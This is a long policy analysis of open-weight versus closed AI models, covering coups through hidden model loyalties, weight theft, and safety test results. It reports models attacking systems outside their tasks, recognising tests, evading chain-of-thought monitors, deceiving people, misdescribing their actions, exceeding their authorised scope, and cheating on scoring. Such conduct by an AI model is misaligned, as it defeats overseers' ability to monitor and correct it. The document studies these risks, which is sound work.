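The exclusion also doesn't account for severity. Open release could make a loss of control harder to stop even if it didn't make one more likely. The strongest reason to leave the risk out would be that open-weight models are too weak to cause such a catastrophe, but that would have to be rechecked with each new model.

Developers can gather better evidence before an accident happens. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Before publishing weights, Z.ai could run a similar test in a well-sealed sandbox on both the original model and versions fine-tuned on ordinary business data, then compare the results with those of a closed model under its usual supervision. If the open-weight versions attacked infrastructure far more often, Z.ai would have the evidence needed under its own framework.

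## What risks come from keeping the strongest models closed?

Keeping the strongest models closed gives control over them to a few people, who could use the models to seize power. Closed weights are also worth stealing, because a thief would get a better model than any that developers have published. Open-weight models that trail the closed ones by several months give some protection against a seizure of power but very little against the danger from theft.

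### How a small group could seize power

A coup has always needed the help of many soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the helpers' work, which would make a coup possible for a very small group or even one person, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
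- The leader of an AI project builds a hidden loyalty into its models. Military robots might pass every security test, for example, and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.
- A few insiders keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons development, persuasion and strategy to themselves, and gather power until they can take over.

Current AI systems couldn't run an army or a civil service, so this danger is further off than AI-assisted hacking. It could still begin before systems are that capable, because a model with a hidden loyalty might help train its successors and pass the loyalty on.

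Testing is a weak defence against hidden loyalties. Suppose a model acts on a hidden loyalty only when it reads a secret phrase of five words, each from a list of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. Watching the people who could plant the loyalty is more practical. Developers can record every change to the training process and require several people to approve it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that AI developers protect themselves against insiders, including the chief executive.

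A coup could also lead to a loss of control over AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. The commenter adds that if the systems did hand power to the plotters, that would at least suggest that alignment was working.

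### How much would open weights help?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Open release gives many more people access, but to older models, so how much it helps depends on how fast AI is improving. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, cites a British government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind has about 35% of the leader's capability on the same measure. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, that share would fall below 2%.

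Citizens with the weights would also have far fewer chips than a company with its own data centres. The company could run many more copies, so an equally good model would not give citizens equal power.

Open weights help more against a slow loss of independence. A newspaper or opposition party that runs its own model can keep working if an AI company cuts it off. Scott Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that open weights are the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user, and that other routes to an independent future are fewer and harder. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. He proposes a shared research programme with enough resources to compete, rather than openness at all costs. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which have both publicly defended open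 weights.

But open weights can also help coup plotters. A general in a country without an AI industry could retrain a downloaded model to obey only him, and no developer could notice or cut off his access. Open release therefore reduces AI companies' control while making armed rulers in other countries less dependent on those companies.

Some governments may also build strong models and never release them. Dario Amodei wrote in a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website that his main worry is an authoritarian state using superior AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its people. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. That threat would be the same whether or not Chinese companies publish other models.

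### What a thief would gain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open weights, possibly without any safeguards. A thief could remove the model's refusals and would lack a company's commercial and legal reasons to be careful.

Theft is worse than open release in one respect, because defenders may not know about it. When Moonshot publishes a model, a bank can download it and use it to look for the same flaws an attacker would find. After a secret theft, the bank doesn't know what attackers have. It also loses the four to eight months that usually pass before an open-weight model matches a closed one. If the thief takes a model the laboratory has used only internally, attackers could have it before any outside defender does.

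A stolen model may reach very few people. A spy agency would probably keep it secret, which would limit the danger from amateurs. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that a thief could also distribute a version without safeguards, creating an open-weight model at the frontier.

### How well do laboratories protect their weights?

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of security in their 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to a summary from Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

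| Security level | What a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by Far.ai, gave a slightly lower estimate, saying that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4. Both estimates are individual judgements, since companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check them.

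Even SL3 takes considerable work. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 security controls and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. SL5, the highest level, is much further away. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is only a first version.

Anthropic has had several lapses. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using a model is not the same as having its weights, but the breach defeated the purpose of restricting access. In another incident, described in Anthropic's August risk report, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters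 off*.

Because model weights are large, laboratories can slow their theft by limiting outgoing network traffic. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which a thief could copy in three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, it would take 144 days. Anthropic has introduced limits like this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme meant to stretch covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. But limits on network traffic won't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

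*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends securing the most dangerous internal models first. These include test versions that don't refuse harmful requests and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A company that protects only its best-known product could leave a model that is more useful to attackers on a less secure server.

Rivals can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this.

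### How competition affects safety

A laboratory that leads its rivals by six months could spend some of that time on safety and still be first. If the lead is only two weeks, almost any delay could let a rival overtake it. Closed laboratories put this pressure on each other even without competition from open-weight developers.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also describes what it sets out in its new safety plans as public goals, not hard commitments.

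The argument for the change is that if a careful laboratory stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. But every laboratory can reason this way. If several are close in capability and each will pause only with a clear lead, none will pause, even if all would prefer a general pause. A written policy doesn't determine what a company will do, though, and Anthropic could still choose to pause.

Open releases can shorten a lead too. Suppose one laboratory is nine months ahead of its nearest closed rival, and open-weight models are five months behind the leader. The rival can download one of those models and build on it, so the lead shrinks to at most about five months. But if the rival was only two months behind, the open release doesn't shorten the lead. The second case looks closer to the situation in 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both completed nearly all of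 Irregular's simulated attacks.

Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Cheap open-weight models could push closed laboratories to release stronger products sooner to keep their paying customers. They could also slow the frontier by taking away revenue that would have paid for training the next model. There is no good measurement of which effect is larger.

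### The letter for open weights

The arrival of Kimi K3 led the Trump administration to consider action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Companies responded on 24 July 2026 with Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), including OpenAI, which signed late.

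The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban. They say that defenders need comparable tools and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If one of those models were breached, or failed in a way outsiders couldn't detect, many organisations would suffer at once. They also argue that customers who hold the weights can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

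When many products rely on a few closed models, a flaw in one model can cause many of them to fail in the same way. Open release doesn't guarantee variety, though, because many products can also inherit a flaw from one popular open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Users of an open-weight model can at least inspect the flaw and repair their own copies.

Most of the signatories have money at stake. *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* (peteridah) points out that Nvidia sells chips to both closed and open-weight developers. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that can run open-weight models, and smaller companies such as Replit can build products on these models without paying frontier prices. OpenAI's interest is less obvious, because it mainly sells closed models and a ban would remove cheap competitors. It may have wanted to avoid a precedent for government control over releases. Fortune (2026)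 asked whether the leading companies' support for keeping Chinese models available was genuine.

OpenAI signed the letter despite warning that a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous capabilities, and that open models would soon match the hacking skills of its July agents. Signing was consistent with these warnings, since the letter leaves room for rules aimed at demonstrated harms, but the warnings are in some tension with the letter's optimism about defence.

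### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic didn't sign. In his post, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals or terrorists.

He agreed with the letter about access and customer control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. He wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, both open and closed. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree.

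Anthropic would benefit commercially from the first two measures, which would slow some of its cheapest competitors. Amodei responded to the charge of self-interest by saying that protecting American companies from competition had never been his goal. The motives of Amodei and the signatories don't settle whether he is right about biology or they are right about hacking.

Alexander finds Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If "dangerous" covers abilities like GLM-5.3's, Amodei's exception could exclude the strongest open-weight models from the start. Alexander is neutral on open weights and says most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too.

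Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, replied to Amodei that AI may soon be very dangerous but that open weights are the mildest of the risks. He argues that the first serious accident will very likely happen inside a frontier laboratory, as the Hugging Face attack did.

### Does precaution fall too heavily on open developers?

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that rules which look neutral can favour closed companies. If a law makes developers liable for what others do with their models, a closed company can monitor customers and suspend accounts, but an open-weight developer can't and may face open-ended liability for versions it has never seen. Exempting small or cheap models doesn't solve this, because the uncertainty about liability begins just as an open-weight model approaches the frontier. Brookings' *Why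 open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to America's lead in AI.

The AI Frontiers article argues that governments should have solid evidence before they restrict openness, and it counts dependence on a few companies as a harm in its own right. It adds that others, such as suppliers of synthetic DNA, can block a dangerous use even when the model doesn't. But it was written in August 2025, when its claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was easier to defend. GLM-5.3 has since built working browser exploits, so the evidence the article asked for is now much stronger for hacking.

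The article's proposed compromise is fairly close to Amodei's. Governments could require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision that takes known risks into account. Even then, a closed company whose model showed a dangerous ability could add classifiers and sell the model to vetted customers, whereas an open-weight developer with the same result might have to retrain the model or keep the weights private. That is a real burden on open developers, but it arises because they can't add protections after release.

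## How does the gap between capability progress and alignment research change the comparison?

The case for keeping the strongest models closed depends on the laboratories being able to control them. If models gain abilities faster than researchers learn to align them, the laboratories' control becomes less certain, and closed models account for more of the risk of losing control. If alignment research catches up, more of the remaining risk comes from open-weight models, because anyone who retrains a copy can undo its alignment.

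### How wide is the gap?

Nobody has a good measure of the gap between capability progress and alignment research. Researchers can track capability with combined test scores, such as Epoch AI's index, or by the length of the tasks that models can finish. The British government estimates that capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. Alignment has no comparable scale, so researchers can't directly compare the two rates of progress.

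Another approach is to compare effort by measuring the share of AI papers, staff or spending that goes to safety. A tiny share would be a sign of neglect, but much of the work counts as both safety and capabilities work. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that concrete progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. His example is training on human feedback, which was key to the first AI assistants. Someone counting safety staff would have to decide whether to include the people who developed it. The share also doesn't show whether the safety work succeeds.

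It is more informative to ask which failures persist as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its hacking task | 55.4% of runs | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% of runs | 19% |
| Caused unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
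| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

On these tests, alignment improved along with capability, but AISI got a worse result when it simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra completed attacks on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Some of the increase may come from skill, since a better hacker finishes more of the attacks it starts. Clearer instructions greatly reduced the problem. OpenAI describes runs in which Astra misbehaved in this way 60 times out of 499 when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and 2 times out of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

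Developers can only track the failures they have thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations, and the company acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It also found that biased reasoning, one of the problems behind those incidents, had become less common across its released models. Known failures are therefore probably declining, but they are an unreliable guide to the failures developers haven't tested for.

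### When models recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never breaks it when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, testers will see it break the rule 5% of the time. A later model that breaks the rule just as often in real tasks but recognises 90% of tests would break it in only 1% of tests, so it would look five times as safe.

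When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, the model's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In one exercise, Astra falsified research data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about whether Astra was aligned.

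OpenAI tried to rule out this explanation for the drop in serious flags in its simulated coding tasks by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

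A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking challenges were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But a model can wrongly conclude that its targets are simulated, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems.

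### Reading a model's reasoning

Since tests can miss so much, developers also monitor models in use. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the chain of thought. Pachocki explains that if training judges only the outcome and not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. Reading the chain of thought helped investigators understand the Hugging Face attack, because the agents had written down much of what they were doing.

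Astra is harder to monitor this way. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did. When testers told Astra only that a monitor was present, it could shorten its reasoning disproportionately and occasionally escape detection. When they asked it to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and had counted this as a safeguard. The Stack reported that even monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did worse at most output lengths.

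Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a plan that needs such reasoning may still be visible. Most of the evasion results also come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that Astra can hide misbehaviour but not that it tends to.

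OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. It is quite confident that the cause wasn't Astra's looped Transformer design, which passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more worried about the precedent, because other companies may extend the technique until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, has called for an industry-wide standard.

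Weaker monitoring removes some of the advantage of closed models. A laboratory can use an unaligned model fairly safely if it notices bad behaviour in time to stop it. OpenAI says that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. People who run open-weight models can also read the chain of thought, but nobody requires them to, and someone who wanted to hide what a copy was doing could retrain it to reveal less.

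### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised and did not check back first.

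Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training an agent to be more persistent can therefore make it both more useful and less well aligned.

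The cancellation supports both sides of the argument about closed laboratories. OpenAI found the problem in testing and gave up a commercially valuable launch because of it. But the model had already been running inside the company, where loss of control is most likely to start. The fault also appeared in the next version after Astra's improvements, so one model's good test results are a poor guide to how the next model will behave.

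OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions and planned to train it with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access helps contain a misaligned model and makes an accident less likely, but it doesn't align the model.

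Laboratories can also narrow the gap by slowing down. During the summer, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. Pachocki hopes such pauses will become common. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

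If AI systems can speed up AI development, they might speed up alignment research too, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggested in April. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, provides the best evidence so far. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, power seeking, flattery and giving in to prompt attacks.

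For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and used it to retrain the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent shared the result with the others. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

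share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one benchmark.

For each of the ten failures, the agents found a method that reduced it. Anthropic reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outscored proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, but those researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' scores were the best of roughly 150 attempts,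 some of which will have benefited from luck.

A smaller test more closely resembled the problem laboratories face. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. If a small amount of work can achieve that much, the share of spending that goes to safety is an even poorer measure of progress.

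These results don't mean that alignment is nearly solved. The agents reduced failures that people already knew how to measure, and they would have nothing to work on if a failure had no benchmark. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might tamper with the scoring.

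AI could also speed up both alignment and capability research yet widen the gap between them, because feedback on alignment is harder to get. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes.

### How the gap shifts the balance

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the state of alignment matters. Let p be the chance that the closed frontier escapes control, and q the chance that open copies cause comparable harm if it does not. The total risk is then:

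p + (1 − p)q

The factor (1 − p) is there because q applies only if closed models haven't already caused the catastrophe. Suppose that q is 2%:

| State of alignment | p | Risk from closed models | Risk from open copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind capability | 30% | 30 points | 1.4 points | 31.4% |
| Nearly caught up | 1% | 1 point | About 2 points | About 3% |

Closed models account for about 96% of the risk in the first row and about a third in the second. Closed and open-weight models contribute equally when p = q / (1 + q), which here is just under 2%.

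The risk from open copies is nearly the same in both rows, but it looks small in the first because the risk from closed models is so large. Ending open release would lower the total risk by 1.4 points in the first row and about 2 in the second, so a government could have almost as much reason to act on open-weight models even when they cause only a small part of the total. But reducing p would be far more valuable in the first row, since each point cut from p lowers the total by 0.98 points.

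The illustration keeps q fixed, though q probably rises and falls with p. If laboratories can't align their closed models, open-weight developers probably can't align theirs either. If the laboratories succeed, their models could help defend against dangerous open copies. The risk from open copies would then fall along with the risk from closed models, and the balance would shift less than the table shows.

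The formula doesn't include any effect of open release on p either. Competition from open-weight models could push laboratories to take more risks, while research on those models could help make closed ones safer. The formula also omits deliberate misuse of closed models, theft of their weights and seizures of power. Good alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent these, because a model that obeys the leader of a coup is aligned with that leader. The single point for closed models in the second row therefore underestimates the total danger they pose.

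### Why alignment doesn't carry over to retrained copies

If a laboratory solved alignment and published its method, open-weight developers could use it too. Unaltered copies of their models might then behave as well as the closed model. But a model's alignment is stored in its weights, along with everything else it has learnt, and further training can change any of it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model, but does not test the claim.

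OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and showed that a skilled team can remove a model's refusals without making it less capable. Broader alignment might be just as easy to change. Training on only 2,400 examples nearly aligned the early version of Opus 4.8, so a similar amount of data might ruin a model's alignment, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

Retraining can also damage alignment by accident. Pachocki warns that a model with generally good intentions can learn to bend its reasoning if enough further training pushes it towards very hard goals. He was describing training inside an AI lab, but a business that trains a downloaded model to find software flaws or make money on the stock market would put it under the same kind of pressure. The business may have no tests that would reveal the damage. When a closed developer lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, it can at least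 examine their versions and switch off a dangerous one.

Most users have no reason to remove a model's alignment, since they don't want an assistant that deceives them or ignores their instructions, but the exceptions could be dangerous. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 170,000 derivatives. If one in 10,000 of these had become seriously misaligned, a rate invented for illustration, there would be at least 17 such models, and people could copy each of them. A misaligned copy is a catastrophic danger only if it is capable enough and defenders can't contain it. Still, solving alignment in closed models could bring p close to zero while leaving q well above zero.

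### Do open weights speed up alignment research?

Open weights could also reduce p by letting more people work on alignment. An outside researcher with only public access to a closed model can study only its answers. With the weights, the researcher can retrain the model in any way, remove its refusals, and examine or alter its internal calculations while it runs. Each of the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's study produced a retrained model, and the agents also used activation steering, which alters those internal calculations. Outsiders couldn't normally do either with a closed model.

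Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argued in June 2025 that this benefit could justify releasing open-weight models even if they gave amateurs significant help with biological weapons. He expected such releases to lead to many deaths. But he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and he thought open weights would reduce it by enough to outweigh the deaths, by helping outside safety researchers and by making society more aware of what AI can do. He was too uncertain to want to campaign for such releases, and he acknowledged that outsiders could also use the weights to make AI more capable.

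Greenblatt's argument depends on how far behind alignment is. By the formula, an open release that lowers p by d reduces the total risk if d is greater than q(1 − p) / (1 − q). With q at 2% and p at 30%, open weights would have to lower p by about 1.4 points, to 28.6%, to offset the harm they do. That seems possible if outside research is useful. With p at 1%, they would have to lower it by about 2 points, which is more than p itself. Greenblatt accepted this limit and said the added risk probably wouldn't be worth taking if he expected people to handle future risks well.

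One objection is that the large models pose most of the danger, while researchers mostly use the small ones. When Greenblatt made his argument, there was little sign that safety researchers were using the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They tended to use models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, which cost much less to run and retrain. If that is still true, developers could publish small models, keep the largest ones closed, and preserve most of the benefit to research.

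Research since then largely supports the objection. In its study, Anthropic used models with about two to seven billion parameters for the main experiments. The largest open-weight model it retrained was Qwen2.5-72B, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost 40 times as large. Palisade Research used a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters to test self-replication. Anthropic's use of these models shows that even a leading closed laboratory finds other companies' open-weight models useful for alignment research. But a few studies can't show what the whole field does, and Anthropic also has large models of its own to study.

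Small models won't be enough for every question. A two-billion-parameter model can't carry out the days-long projects in which the harder failures may appear, and it may be much worse than a large model at recognising tests. To study these problems, outsiders need either large open-weight models or better access to closed ones. Their current access can be very limited. Apollo had Astra's chain of thought for only two days and had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it couldn't compare the two. If laboratories let independent researchers retrain closed models and examine their internals on the laboratories' own servers, the case for publishing the largest weights would be much weaker, as Greenblatt also acknowledged.

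He expected open release to become harmful overall once models could replicate on their own or substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. By 2026, Palisade had shown that a downloadable Qwen model could copy itself between deliberately vulnerable machines. His argument still supports publishing models well below those thresholds, but it gives much weaker support for publishing the most capable models of late 2026.

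## How do researchers turn this evidence into risk estimates, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Researchers combine test results with judgements about how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do. The resulting estimates show which assumptions matter most, but their ranges are very wide, and most estimates don't compare closed and open-weight models.

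### Greenblatt's rough calculation

In his argument for open release, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year if they significantly helped amateurs make biological weapons. Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes, so the number can be large even if most years pass without an attack.

Greenblatt's figure is unusual because it compares the two practices. It is the difference between a world where developers publish such models and one where nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards against this kind of misuse.

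In Greenblatt's estimate, most of the deaths would come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. He didn't show the calculation, but he may have assumed some of both, since he expected rare, extreme outcomes to make up much of the average harm.

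One reader thought the 0.1% estimate was too low and asked where it came from. Another pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of attackers lowers the risk substantially, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability this small.

A third reader compared Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths with the historical toll of epidemics and pandemics. The reader estimated that these killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or about 2.36 million people a year at today's population. Another 100,000 deaths would add about 4%. This shows that Greenblatt's figure isn't wildly out of scale, but not that it is right, because the historical average provides almost no evidence about deliberate attacks. The reader had little idea whether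 100,000 was too high or too low.

Greenblatt still thought such releases might reduce total risk, because he expected an AI takeover to be far worse. He put expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. If open weights helped outside safety researchers enough to lower that share to 19.99%, they would save about 820,000 expected lives, more than eight years of deaths at his rate. But if they raised the share by 0.01 points, perhaps by helping outsiders build more capable AI, they would add about 820,000 expected deaths. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so his conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open weights raise or lower the share.

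### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

A more careful estimate divides the attack into stages. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for one scenario, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He estimated six parameters from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. These are his central estimates of five of them for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, one of the three groups he considered:

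| Parameter | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 in a million | 0.06 in a million |
| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti left the sixth parameter, the chance that police or other defences stop the attacker, unchanged. With all three groups included, AI help raised the number of people able to carry out such an attack from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

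Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths is far lower than Greenblatt's 100,000 because Righetti's central epidemic kills 2.5 million people instead of 30 million. His estimated increase in the probability of an epidemic, about 0.85 percentage points, is more than twice what Greenblatt's figure requires. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI help, 1,200 to 305,000 a year, includes Greenblatt's figure.

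Righetti's result depends on the assumptions that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that developers and governments do nothing more to prevent misuse. The mid-2025 laboratory trial found no such gain, although it was too small to rule out one nearly that large. Righetti also treats AI help as equally available to everyone, so his result can't show how much of the danger would remain if the AI models were closed.

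### Asking experts directly

Researchers can also ask experts for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median answers were:

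| What the experts assumed | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

For the last row, the experts assumed that the most capable models had to have closed weights, that developers had protected them against prompt attacks, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 points of risk that AI had added.

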